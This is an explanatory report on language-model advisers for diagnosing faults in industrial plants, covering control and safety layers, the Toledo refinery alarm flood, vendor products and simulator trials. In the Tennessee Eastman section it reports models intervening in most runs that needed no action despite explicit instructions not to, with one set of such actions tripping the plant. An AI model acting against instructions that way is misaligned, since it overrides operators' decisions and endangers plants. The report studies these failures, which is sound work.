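# AI advice to plant operators after a fault: misdiagnosis, over-reliance and human override

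## How does a plant respond to a fault, and where does an AI adviser come in?

An AI adviser is a computer system that diagnoses faults in an industrial plant and advises the staff on how to respond. Some may also act on the plant directly. The plants are refineries, chemical works, power stations and waterworks, where pipes connect the equipment so closely that a fault in one vessel soon disturbs the next. Older diagnostic software worked mostly from rules and equations that engineers wrote by hand. Recent advisers use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can draw on manuals and procedures as well as sensor readings. Their users are operators, who run the plant from a control room, and technicians, who work on the equipment.

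A plant that installs this kind of adviser already has several layers of protection, and what the adviser can add depends on where those layers fail. When a pump fails on a distillation column, each layer has a role.

### From a failed pump to a trip

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Vapour rises through a stack of trays, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid, which collects in a drum. Some of the liquid leaves as product. A pump returns the rest, called reflux, to the top tray, and it runs down the column against the rising vapour. Without reflux, the top of the column heats up, the product loses purity and the trays begin to run dry.

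*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates this failure in a model plant that makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour. The reflux pump stops ten minutes into the run. If nobody intervenes, the plant shuts itself down 6.9 minutes later, although a healthy standby pump is available the whole time.

The basic control system reacts first. It consists of automatic loops that hold flows, levels, temperatures and pressures at their target values, or setpoints. The model plant has eight, and each recalculates its output once a minute by the rule

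output = b + K·e + I

where e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, K is a fixed gain, b is the normal output and I is a running total built up from past gaps. One loop holds the temperature of the top tray by adjusting the reflux. As the tray warms, both K·e and I push for more reflux, but the pump is dead and none comes. The output climbs to its maximum and stays there. Liquid meanwhile backs up in the drum, where another loop responds by drawing off more product. Both loops are working correctly, and neither can start a pump.

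The next response is an alarm, which sounds when a measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers set the threshold short of the dangerous limit so that there is time to act. The model plant has 22 alarms. A stopped pump triggers its own top-priority alarm, and the same fault can then trigger alarms for drum level, tray liquid and product quality. The designers gave each alarm a margin to stop it from flickering on and off. A high alarm that comes on at a value L clears only when the reading drops below L minus a set amount, and acknowledging an alarm changes nothing in the plant.

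The operator must then work out what the alarms mean by separating the root cause, the fault that started the disturbance, from the symptoms that followed it. Here the failed pump is the root cause, and the hot tray and rising drum level are symptoms. If the operator responds to the symptoms by trying to get more cooling from the temperature loop, nothing improves, because that loop is already at its limit. Starting the standby pump restores the flow.

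If nobody does so, the liquid on the bottom tray falls to a fixed minimum and triggers the safety instrumented system, a separate automatic system that shuts equipment down when a dangerous limit is reached. It stops the feed, the reactor's heating and outflow, and the steam that boils the column. This protective shutdown, called a trip, does not repair the pump, and it is expensive. Vyas and Mercangöz assume that each plant stop costs $20,000. Alhazmi (2026) points out in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* that a sudden shutdown also puts equipment through risky transient conditions. Operators therefore have good reason to fix the fault before the trip, and an adviser is meant to help them do that.

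Engineers keep the safety instrumented system separate from the basic control system because one defect could otherwise disable both. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes the process industry's standard on these systems, warned in its guidance that a valve used for both control and shutdown is not available for the shutdown if it fails dangerously (IEC, 2003). A shared sensor creates the same problem. In one of the acetone model's faults, the reactor's pressure gauge reads 1.2 bar low. The control loop acts on the false reading, but the safety logic uses the true pressure and still trips at the right point. Separation also lets staff change control settings, which they do often, without having to retest and reapprove the safety system.

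Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), extends the principle of independence to power supplies, cable routes and maintenance procedures, because these can also fail for both systems at once. Even an independent safety system is limited by the physical equipment. It can correctly signal a vent to open fully but get only a fifth of the expected flow because the vent is blocked.

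### Alarm floods

The reflux pump fault is easy to diagnose because the pump's own alarm points almost directly to the cause. In a real upset, an alarm like that can be hard to spot among many others. An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than one operator can deal with them, usually defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), one console received 3,712 alarms in the twelve hours up to the fire. The average in January of that year had been about five an hour. In the last two hours before the fire, it received between 24 and 281 alarms every ten minutes.

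At 5:41 p.m. an operator opened a valve to relieve an overfull drum, which sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, towards another tower. The tower overflowed into a vessel that normally held only fuel gas, and the vessel's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. There were 55 alarms in the few minutes before the operator radioed the workers outside at 6:17. The most frequent alarm in the hour before the fire indicated high flow from the overflowing section into the gas vessel, which pointed to the liquid's source. It sounded 22 times in one minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until 7:04, about 18 minutes after the fire began. The two men outside had been draining the vessel as fast as they could, as the control room had instructed by radio, and had released naphtha onto the ground.

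The CSB blames the alarm flood, but also faults the refinery for weak safeguards against overfilling and for not shutting the unit down. It concludes that operators with fewer alarms to handle might have traced the liquid to its source and closed the valve.

### How a language-model adviser works

Vyas and Mercangöz's system is unusually well documented, so we can trace how it handles the failed reflux pump, from sensor reading to recommendation.

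No language model takes part in the first step, anomaly detection. Every half minute a statistical routine reads 34 measurements and the outputs of the eight control loops. Engineers have fitted it beforehand to 3,040 samples of normal running, from which it extracts 23 patterns in the way the readings usually move together (the method is principal component analysis). It then computes two numbers:

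T² = t Λ⁻¹ tᵀ and Q = ‖z − tPᵀ‖²

Here z is the current set of readings, each rescaled by its normal average and spread; P contains the learned patterns; t is the plant's position along those patterns; and Λ contains the usual variance along each. T² grows when the plant moves unusually far along the learned patterns. Q grows when readings that normally move together stop doing so, as happens when a sensor drifts. The routine confirms a fault once T² or Q has exceeded its threshold for three consecutive samples. In a separate test with the same pump failure, confirmation took two minutes. At that speed, about five of the 6.9 minutes would remain.

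The routine also ranks the readings that contributed most to the anomaly. For the reflux pump, these are the drum level and the output of the top-temperature loop. The language model receives this ranking along with the active alarms, the state of each pump, the loops that have hit their limits, recent trends, and a rough estimate of the time left before each limit, which is the remaining distance divided by the current rate of change. It also receives a catalogue of known faults, from which it returns a ranked list of candidates, with the evidence for and against each and the checks an operator could make to tell them apart.

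In the next step, retrieval, the program looks up the leading candidates in a store of plant knowledge, in this case a network of 680 items (equipment, alarms, interlocks, fault modes, permitted actions) joined by 1,157 links. It collects every item one link away from the top three candidates and the active alarms. For a suspected reflux-pump failure, it finds the standby pump and the command that starts it. Other advisers search manuals and written procedures instead. Both methods are meant to give the model facts about the particular plant, so that it need not rely on what it learned in training.

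A planning step uses this material to draft a short brief covering the suspected fault, the aim, the available measures and the limits on their use. The language model turns the brief into at most three commands and a justification. A system that only advises would show the operator the same content as a list of steps.

Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated clock while the model worked, so their trials cannot show whether it would answer within those five minutes.

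Much of an AI adviser's competence depends on the ordinary code around the model. Alhazmi tested language models on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a common test case for decades. The models received a summary of limited length, which listed active alarms and the margins to each limit first so that they would not be cut off during an alarm flood. Varying the calculated quantities in that summary changed the range of upsets that the models could detect and correct.

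Two older aids do a similar job. One is the alarm-response sheet, a written instruction for a single alarm. When safety depends on an alarm, HSE passes on industry advice that the response should be "simple, obvious and invariant" and that operators should train in it. The sheet for a stopped reflux pump might read, "Start the standby pump and confirm the flow." An operator can follow it in seconds, and it gives the same answer every time. But it treats each alarm as a separate problem, so it is little use to someone who has received 55 alarms in a few minutes.

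The other is the rule-based expert system. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a system as a knowledge base of facts and rules, and an inference engine that applies them to the case at hand. The system can combine several symptoms, and it applies its rules the same way every time. But people must supply every fact and rule, and the system cannot work out new ones from data.

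Alhazmi compared the two approaches by giving a scripted supervisor the same summary, permitted actions and safety checks as the language models. The models identified underlying causes that the rule tables missed, and they stabilised almost every disturbance that tripped the plant under its simplest control scheme. But in the five scenarios built around such trips, the plant's full conventional control scheme also kept it within limits without a language model. The models also had access to a simulation that included the exact state of the plant and the disturbance under way, which no real control room has.

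Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, favour language models for recovery planning but rule them out where a rule base already covers the problem, the range of faults is narrow, or the plant must react within milliseconds. By that test, the reflux pump does not need a language model. A checked response sheet also avoids the errors they list as typical of these models, which may invent component names, propose steps the plant cannot carry out, or ignore valve limits.

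### Three authority levels

The same recommendation carries different risks depending on what the AI is allowed to do with it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the actions that industrial language models recommend, distinguishes three levels of authority.

| Authority level | What the AI may do | With the failed reflux pump |
|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Explain, rank problems, recommend checks, suggest passing the decision upwards | Reports that the pump has probably stopped and suggests checking the standby |
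| Propose for approval | Put forward a limited corrective action, which a person accepts or refuses | Offers "start the standby pump" and waits |
| Act within set limits | Choose from a fixed list of actions inside fixed operating bounds | Sends the start command itself |

Under their scheme, the level may drop during an upset, for instance when sensor data become unreliable. Model output calling for a higher level is never a sufficient reason to raise it. In the trials by Vyas and Mercangöz, the AI worked at the highest of these levels. It could change setpoints and start spare pumps, but it could not alter or bypass the trips.

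Commercial descriptions distinguish less finely between levels of AI involvement. In *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?*, the control-system maker Emerson stresses that its AI does not control the process, but also offers recommended corrective actions and step-by-step troubleshooting. Misra and colleagues would let an advise-only system recommend checks but not give an instruction ready to execute. A product with no connection to any valve can therefore still give the kind of advice they reserve for a higher level.

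An AI adviser with no connection to the control system can still affect the plant through the operator. If it recommends a lower setpoint and the operator types it in, the control loop moves the valve just as it would on a direct command. Advice can also do harm through inaction, since an operator who reads that an alarm is probably caused by a faulty sensor may leave a real leak alone. Toledo shows that a message can lead directly to physical action, though no AI was involved. Two men went to drain a vessel by hand after a radio message from the control room, and no automatic system checked the instruction before they opened the valves. A safety instrumented system monitors only the variables its designers chose, so for anything else the person who receives the advice may be the only check on it.

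### The case for an adviser

The plainest argument for an AI adviser is workload, since a person can handle roughly one alarm a minute and a program can sort through hundreds. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a study of language-model agents for fault recovery, adds that expertise varies from shift to shift, so the quality of the response depends on who is on duty.

Part of the workload can be reduced more simply, by changing alarm settings. At Toledo, six repeating alarms produced nearly half of the 765 alarms in the last 75 minutes. CSB concluded that fuller use of standard settings, such as a wider margin before an alarm clears or a short delay before it sounds, would have made the alarms more manageable. The refinery's present owner now tracks every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, and CSB has closed its recommendation on the subject. An AI adviser would have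 depended on the same instruments as the operators, including a flow meter that was beyond its range that day and gave a misleading reading. An operator had temporarily silenced the two high-level alarms on the tower that was overflowing, so an adviser that read only the list of active alarms would have missed them as well.

A lack of experience is harder to fix by adjusting settings. Veteran operators take unwritten knowledge with them when they retire, and serious upsets are too rare for their successors to learn quickly. Operators at Toledo often qualified for the crude-oil unit with little or no practice in handling upsets, and the unit had no training simulator. Emerson promises "expert-level insights" for less experienced staff, which would address this gap, but that is a vendor's claim about its own product.

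Some faults fall outside every procedure. Vyas and colleagues argue that fixed recovery logic handles only what its designers foresaw, and that the knowledge needed for anything else is scattered across piping diagrams, interlock lists and informal notes, which a language model can read together. The research systems test this claim only partly. They can recognise listed faults in unfamiliar combinations and work out a response, but they cannot name an unlisted fault, because Alhazmi's models choose their diagnosis from a closed list of twelve and those of Vyas and Mercangöz choose from a catalogue.

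A fault can be foreseeable even when no procedure covers it. The Toledo refinery had no procedure for losing all the circulating streams that cool the crude-oil tower, although CSB considered that event predictable, and the refinery wrote one after the fire. The overflow had also happened before. In 2019 naphtha backed up through the same bypass line into the same gas vessel, and staff dealt with it by draining the vessel into closed equipment and a sewer and by cutting back the valve that stayed open in 2022. The company investigated and wrote a report but did little to make its operators aware of what had happened. An AI adviser with access to that report could have shown it to the control room in the half hour between the first high-level alarm and the fire, if it had matched the rising level to the 2019 overflow.

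## Which AI advisers do plants use, and what is known of their results?

The US nuclear industry now has an AI tool for the kind of search that might have helped at Toledo. NIVA, which Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026, finds past events that resemble a current problem and answers questions about them. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, a company that operates 21 reactors was among the early users in a six-month pilot. A version for troubleshooting faults is still in development.

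In other industries, tools that diagnose faults are already on sale or on trial. The table summarises seven systems as their developers describe them.

| System | What it reads | What it tells the user | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson's Ovation AI Agents | Alarms, trips, equipment conditions and start-up sequences in power and water plants | Which alarms matter most, the likely root cause, what to do | Announced July 2026, for release that autumn |
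| ControlRooms' Agentic Troubleshooting System | Instrument readings, engineering documents, procedures, operators' notes | Early signs of trouble and how to deal with them | Launched September 2026 |
| ABB's Augmented Operator | Process history, alarm logs, past operator actions, written reports | What is abnormal, similar past events, the predicted effect of a change | On sale |
| Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant | Live and historical plant data | Which disturbance or alarm is coming | On sale, after pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies |
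| Hitachi's fault-diagnosis agent | Equipment drawings, maintenance records, the technician's account of the failure | Likely causes, parts to check, repairs | Factory trial from April 2025; on sale since February 2026 |
| NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint | Factory data and inspection results | The cause of a defect and a recommended fix | Early access, November 2026 |
| Argonne's PRO-AID with a language model | Sensor readings, checked against a physics model of the plant | The diagnosis, and answers to questions about it | Research |

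Nearly all the evidence on how well these systems work comes from the companies that sell them, and none of the published figures is an error rate from daily use.

Most of the seven only advise. Emerson's agents can also act once a person approves, and NVIDIA lets developers choose which decisions need an operator's review. Honeywell plans more autonomy in a newer product, described in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). Systems that only advise can still be very specific. In Hitachi's (2025) example for another of its agents, Naivy, a temperature is rising somewhere in a facility, and the agent shows a field worker the way to the right valve and advises turning it 30 degrees.

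### Advice in the control room

Emerson already sells a question-and-answer tool, Ovation Virtual Advisor, which draws on manuals and the control system's history. It also looks for faults, but the examples in Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) are faults in the control system's own computers, such as a full disk or an overloaded processor. The five new agents extend this fault-finding to the plant itself. One sorts alarms when many arrive at once, and another compares alarms, trips and equipment conditions to find a root cause.

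Emerson (2026) says that the agents cut diagnosis from hours or days to minutes, and supports this with two anecdotes. In one, an agent took seconds to trace a stalled automatic sequence to a failed permissive, a condition that must hold before the next step can start. In the other, an agent noticed an early sign of equipment trouble at a large utility. Emerson does not say how many other cases the agents handled, or how many they got wrong.

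ControlRooms reports its results mostly in money. In Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the company says it is "live at over 30 plants globally" and earns its customers tens of millions of dollars. One customer forecasts an extra $25 million in operating earnings by 2030. The company does not say how many of these plants run the new agents rather than its earlier software. It also promises fewer false positives but does not give a rate.

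The Honeywell figures are more informative because they concern particular events at one site, TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Frederic Robert, an engineer at the refinery, presented them at a Honeywell users' conference. Dips in steam pressure there could trip a compressor and shut down the coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil. Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports that the assistant warned operators of five dips an average of 12 minutes ahead, within the target of 10 to 15 minutes. Operators used the time to switch off less important equipment, and the compressor kept running.

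Robert's figures don't include how many dips came without a warning or how many warnings were not followed by a dip. The number of false warnings matters because five correct warnings out of six would be excellent, but operators would soon learn to ignore a system that was right only five times in fifty. A second forecast, of when operators must clear coke from the furnace tubes, was also accurate, but the refinery had tested it only once. Industry EMEA's *AI Assistant Predicts Industrial Alarms Before Occurrence* gives a shorter warning time of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm, as a combined figure for the pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies.

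All of these figures measure forecasting, not diagnosis. The part of the Port Arthur project closest to an AI adviser is a tool that shows operators how colleagues have responded to the same alarm. TotalEnergies was still assessing it in November 2025.

ABB developed its system with the Norwegian oil producer OKEA in a project that began in 2020. Tan, Schmidt and colleagues built it around five questions an operator might ask: whether anything is wrong, why, what to do about it, whether that will work, and whether it has happened before. The software suggests what to do by looking for typical sequences in the plant's log of operator actions, such as valve movements and setpoint changes. This method is weak because the log records what operators did, which may not have been the best response.

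ABB trained a neural network to predict whether an action will work, in place of a conventional simulator. A simulator of a moderately complex plant runs five to ten times faster than the plant. If the plant takes an hour to settle after a change, the operator waits 6 to 12 minutes for each option, which is too long to compare several. ABB tested the network on data from OKEA's Draugen platform. The network predicted ten minutes ahead how a change in pump speed would affect signals that can cause a trip. Tan and colleagues call the test successful but give no prediction error.

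The product ABB now sells is narrower than the research design. ABB's *Real-Time Intelligence and Decision Support* lists three functions: spotting anomalies, searching past events and predicting the effect of a change. It does not list root-cause analysis, which was meant to explain why something had gone wrong.

### Advice for technicians

Hitachi makes the most precise claim about diagnostic accuracy. Maintenance technicians use its agent on a tablet when they find a failed pump or valve. In April 2025, at the start of a trial in a Daikin air-conditioner factory in Sakai, Japan, Hitachi (2025) announced that the agent had identified causes and repairs with over 90% accuracy in a preliminary test, taking less than ten seconds each time. According to a footnote, the test covered five failure situations for five types of equipment. Two experienced technicians scored the answers on a five-point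 scale.

Hitachi's researchers later described the 90% as something other than accuracy. Yoshimura and Nonaka (2026), in *Industrial AI Agents Beyond RAG*, call it recall:

recall = expert answers that also appear in the AI's output ÷ all expert answers

The language model GPT-4o scored 67% on this measure when it had past work records but no drawings. Recall doesn't count wrong suggestions, so an agent that listed every part of a machine would score 100%. In Hitachi's example, a refrigerant cylinder filled to 530 grams instead of 500, and the agent suggested that either a pair of solenoid valves had malfunctioned or an automatic valve was leaking internally. A technician in a factory can check both possibilities, but an operator with five minutes before a trip may only have time for one.

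The drawings seem to help. An early version of the agent searched only manuals and past records, and it wrongly attributed the overfilled cylinder to a faulty sensor. A technician who followed its advice would have recalibrated a working sensor. The later version also uses the equipment's piping diagrams, represented as a network of parts and connections, and follows a fixed method of accident analysis. Preparing the diagrams takes work at each new site, and Moriyama notes in a sponsored article on Hitachi's research website that people still have to interpret them for the AI.

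Daikin's technicians told Hitachi that the agent was about as good as an average colleague. A newer trial is testing whether that holds at Mitsubishi Chemical's plant in Yokkaichi, where the equipment can contain hot, pressurised or toxic material. In its Japanese-language announcement of December 2025, Hitachi calls this the agent's first use in the process industries. In this trial, the agent also receives operating data, inspection histories, images and sound. Yoshimura and Nonaka mention the trial in their May 2026 slides but give no results.

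NVIDIA's blueprint is a design that other developers can build on. In its main example, a camera on a circuit-board assembly line flags a defect, a robot takes the board away for repair, and an agent writes a report on the cause. NVIDIA (2026) mentions cost savings of up to 20% at a Siemens factory, but these come from planning rush orders, not diagnosing faults.

### PRO-AID: a physics engine with a language model

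Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, designed its system so that a physics-based program called PRO-AID diagnoses the fault and a language model explains the diagnosis. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes how the two work together.

PRO-AID contains equations that the sensor readings should satisfy when nothing is wrong. In a heat exchanger, for instance, the hot stream should lose as much heat as the cold stream gains. A simplified version of that check is

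r = F₁·c·(hot inlet − hot outlet) − F₂·c·(cold outlet − cold inlet)

where F₁ and F₂ are the flows of the hot and cold streams, c is the liquid's heat capacity, and the brackets contain temperatures. The difference r, known as a residual, stays close to zero in normal running. If the sensor at the hot outlet reads 10 °C too high, the hot stream appears to lose less heat than the cold stream gains, and r moves away from zero.

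A single residual cannot identify the fault, because any of the sensors in the equation could be wrong, or the exchanger could be at fault. PRO-AID therefore calculates several residuals from different sets of sensors. The program uses the available readings to calculate values that the plant has no sensors to measure. Each fault disturbs a particular combination of residuals, and the program searches for the fault that matches the observed combination.

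The language model, GPT-4 in the published version, receives a list of the sensors, the possible faults, the links between them and the current diagnosis. The operator can then ask it why PRO-AID ruled out other faults, or how a particular sensor has been behaving.

Dave and colleagues demonstrated this on one fault. Staff at an Argonne test facility added 10 °C to one temperature sensor's reading in a liquid sodium loop. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero, and only a fault in that sensor fitted the pattern. GPT-4 reported the diagnosis correctly and explained that other faults would have disturbed a different set of residuals.

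GPT-4 listed the faults that PRO-AID had ruled out, from F1 to F9, but skipped F5, and Dave and colleagues do not explain the omission. When they asked about a healthy sensor, GPT-4 interpreted the sensor's statistics itself. It described the readings as "becoming less consistent over time" but correctly concluded that the sensor was working normally. So an operator who asks whether to trust a sensor may get the language model's interpretation instead of PRO-AID's diagnosis.

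Argonne National Laboratory has since used AI to help build the physics model as well. An AI model that can read images turns the plant's piping diagram into input for PRO-AID. This saves engineers work, but a misread diagram could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Argonne says it has also used PRO-AID in simulator studies with nuclear operators and on data from two US utilities, but it gives no error rates for either.

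### What field evidence would need to show

Plant staff who want to rely on an adviser need to know its error rate for each type of fault, since an average can hide the dangerous cases. An adviser that correctly diagnoses 95 routine pump failures and misses five toxic leaks is right 95% of the time. Simulator benchmarks can measure errors on artificial faults, but real plants also have worn equipment, outdated drawings and disconnected sensors.

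Serious faults are rare, so this evidence would take a long time to collect. To show with 95% confidence that its adviser misdiagnoses a certain fault less than 1% of the time, a vendor would need about 300 independent cases without an error, because an adviser with a 1% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of diagnosing them all correctly (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). One plant may never see 300 cases of the same serious fault, but a vendor with dozens of customers could pool their records.

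The records should also show whether staff followed the advice and whether the advice was right. Clearer explanations may be needed if operators often reject good advice, but they could increase over-reliance if operators often accept bad advice. Many plants already keep logs of operator actions like the one ABB used. If the adviser also saved each recommendation with the time, an analyst could match it to what the operator did next.

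Finally, the record should compare what happened to the plant with what happened in similar faults where operators had no adviser. At Port Arthur the compressor kept running through the five pressure dips, but Control Global does not report how often it used to trip during dips of that size, so nobody can tell how many shutdowns the warnings prevented.

### Reported accidents

A single search of recent news found no industrial accident attributed to AI advice. The search did not cover incident databases, so it is weak evidence that no such accident has happened. The closest result was an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, on 4 June 2025, which caused an estimated $95 million in damage. Flammable gas had flowed back into a furnace and ignited. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) attributed this to valves being opened inadvertently (gHale, 2026, *Inadvertent Valve Opening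 Led to Chem Plant Blast*).

Accidents caused by bad AI advice could be hard to recognise. If an operator carries out the advice, the plant's log will record only the operator's action. Investigators would have to ask what advice the operator had seen, and the AI system would have to have saved it.

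## How reliably do AI agents find the cause of a fault?

The vendors' figures don't include an error rate from daily use, so the best evidence on misdiagnosis comes from tests on simulated plants and recorded faults, where the testers know the true cause. In the most detailed of these tests, by Alhazmi, the main model's first diagnosis was right in 10 of 39 runs and its final diagnosis was right in 26. Some of the errors were the model's own, but others come from the way plants behave and would also trouble a human operator.

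### Why different faults look alike

Consider a reactor that gives off heat, with cooling water to carry the heat away. Vyas and colleagues simulate such a reactor and point out that a cooling valve stuck nearly closed limits the cooling in the same way as fouling, a layer of deposits on the surface that the heat has to cross. The heat that the water removes is

Q = F·c·(T_out − T_in)

where F is the water's flow in kilograms per second, c is its heat capacity (4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree), and the temperatures are those at which it leaves and enters. Suppose that the reactor runs at 70 °C, that the water enters at 20 °C, and that the reaction produces 168 kilowatts. With illustrative figures, the two faults compare like this:

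| | Temperature loop's output | Water flow | Water leaves at | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Mid-range | 4 kg/s | 30 °C | 168 kW |
| Valve stuck nearly closed | Maximum | 1.5 kg/s | 40 °C | 126 kW |
| Fouled surface | Maximum | 6 kg/s | 25 °C | 126 kW |

Either fault leaves 42 kilowatts of heat in the reactor, so the reactor warms at the same rate, the same high-temperature alarm sounds, and the control loop calls for maximum cooling. The cooling water flow distinguishes the faults, because it is low if the valve has stuck and high if the surface has fouled. If the plant has no flow meter there, the temperature of the cooling water leaving the reactor can be used instead. The distinction matters because a technician may be able to free a valve within minutes, while a fouled surface means cutting the feed and cleaning the equipment later. However good its language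 model, an adviser that receives only the reactor temperature and the loop's output cannot tell the two faults apart.

Control loops can also hide a fault until it is well advanced. If the pump that empties a tank slowly wears out, the level loop opens the outlet valve a little further each day. The level stays on target and no alarm sounds. Once the valve is fully open, the level begins to rise, and the operator gets a level alarm weeks after the pump began to fail. *From Detection to Action* adds that symptoms depend on the state of the plant. For instance, a valve stuck at 40% open causes no trouble until the plant needs it at 60%.

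A faulty sensor can make it look as if the process itself has changed. In the acetone plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulate, a valve controls the reactor's pressure by letting hydrogen out. When the gauge starts to read 1.2 bar low, the pressure appears to fall. The control loop closes the valve, hydrogen builds up, and the true pressure rises until the gauge shows the target again. The operator then sees a normal reading, although the reactor is 1.2 bar above its target.

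A second gauge exposes the error. The summary that Alhazmi's software prepares for the language model includes a residual, like those in PRO-AID, for pairs of related instruments:

r = (a − b) − (a₀ − b₀)

Here a and b are the two gauges' current readings, and a₀ and b₀ are earlier ones. A real pressure change moves both readings together, so it cancels out, but drift in one gauge changes r. A third reading is needed to tell which gauge is wrong.

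Recycle streams also make the cause of a fault harder to find. Many plants send unreacted material back to the reactor, so a disturbance can travel round the loop and set off alarms in equipment upstream of where it began.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

Researchers often test diagnosis on the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated plant that Alhazmi used, partly because it recycles gas. Downs and Vogel published it in 1993. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) lists its five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper. The reactor turns gases into liquid products and gives off heat. The condenser and separator split the liquid from the leftover gas, the compressor returns the gas to the reactor, and the stripper purifies the liquid.

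The reactor is unstable, so it drifts from its operating point unless control loops hold it there. The plant shuts down automatically if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C, or if the reactor, separator or stripper holds too much or too little liquid.

One of its standard faults changes the ratio of two ingredients, A and C, in a feed stream. The wrong mixture accumulates in the recycle loop, and with only the basic control loops running, the reactor trips on high pressure about four hours later. The operator gets a pressure alarm, but the cause is the feed's composition.

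### Alhazmi's test

Alhazmi put language models in charge of this plant for 48 simulated hours at a time, in 13 scenarios. Five needed no action because the basic loops could handle them. Five would trip the reactor on high pressure unless someone intervened. The other three required a different grade of product, which the basic loops could not deliver. Each of four model configurations ran every scenario three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs per configuration. The configurations were Claude Sonnet 5 at high and at low reasoning effort, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

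Every run with a model began with two parts of the plant's control scheme switched off, as often happens in practice when a gas analyser is out of service. These were the composition trims, which correct the mix of ingredients, and the overrides, which cut production when the pressure nears its limit. The software consulted the model after each new alarm and at least every two hours. Each time, the model chose one diagnosis from the list of twelve and one action. It could switch on the trims or overrides, change one of nine setpoints, start one of four prepared procedures, order a shutdown, or do nothing.

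For comparison, Alhazmi ran the same scenarios with the basic loops alone, with the full conventional control scheme, and with a scripted table of nine alarm-response rules that had the same information and options as the models.

| Supervisor | Trips (39 runs) | Needless interventions (15 runs) | Final diagnosis correct (39 runs) | Correct diagnosis reached and kept (39 runs) | Mean production (m³) |
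|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loops alone | 15 | 0 | – | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | – | – | 1,123 |
| Rule table | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort (main model) | 0 | 9 | 26 | 22 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 27 | 24 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 10 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 25 | 15 | 1,058 |

The models kept the plant running in 153 of 156 runs, a strong result for general-purpose software with no training on this plant. But under conventional control the plant never tripped and produced more. On this evidence, operators have little reason to hand control to a language model when a plant's full control scheme is working. The models were clearly better at naming causes, which conventional control does not do and the rule table did very badly.

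Some actions work against many faults, so the rule table could avoid every trip while almost never identifying the cause. In a separate set of 64 scenarios that Alhazmi ran without language models, switching on the overrides kept the plant running for every type of disturbance. Other actions suit only one type. A 25% cut in production succeeded every time the plant lost a feed, but failed in 91% of cases where the feed's composition had changed. An adviser that mistakes a changed feed composition for a lost feed could give good reasons for the cut and still let the plant trip.

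### Late and unstable diagnoses

The main model named the right cause at some point in 33 of its 39 runs. It later dropped the right answer in 11 of those runs and returned to it by the end in only four of the 11. GLM-5.2 was even less steady, revising its diagnosis an average of 2.6 times per run.

An operator who acted on the main model's first diagnosis would have been wrong about three times in four. This figure may somewhat understate the model's ability, because most of the disturbances began two hours into the run, just when the first routine check was due, and some first diagnoses may have come before the fault had left much trace. Later diagnoses are more likely to be right, but an operator facing a trip in a few minutes may get only the first one. An operator who does wait sees a series of diagnoses, with no indication of which to believe.

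### Acting when nothing needs doing

In the five scenarios that needed no action, the four configurations intervened in 40 of 60 runs. They did so even though Alhazmi had instructed the models to leave self-correcting disturbances alone, and each summary included an exact forecast of the next six hours if nobody acted.

Of those 40 interventions, 39 did not trip the plant. But if an adviser recommends a change in two out of three harmless upsets, operators will either make many pointless changes or learn to ignore its advice. The rule table intervened less often in these scenarios, with 4 interventions in 15 runs. In the larger set of 64 scenarios, however, it intervened in 58% of the runs that needed nothing, so unnecessary intervention is not limited to language models.

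### The three trips

The first trip followed a misdiagnosis. The feed's composition had changed as production was rising, but Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort diagnosed a sticking valve. It switched on the overrides and changed vessel levels four times. It did not switch on the composition trims, the only measure aimed at the real fault, until 4.6 hours. By then liquid was surging through the plant, and the stripper overfilled at 11.6 hours.

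At high effort, the model identified the composition fault in the same scenario with the same noise. It switched on the trims at 3.6 hours, cut production in stages and kept the plant running. Over all 39 runs, however, the low-effort version got one more final diagnosis right than the high-effort version, so this pair of runs doesn't show that more reasoning prevents misdiagnosis.

GLM-5.2 caused the second trip by intervening when no intervention was needed. The feed's composition was varying at random, which the basic control loops can handle, and the reactor pressure was close to normal. The model diagnosed several faults at once and took five actions between 4 and 9.6 hours: it switched on the overrides, cut production by a quarter, switched on the trims, and changed two reactor setpoints. Together, these actions made the liquid levels swing, and the plant tripped at 16.5 hours when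 the level in the stripper fell too low.

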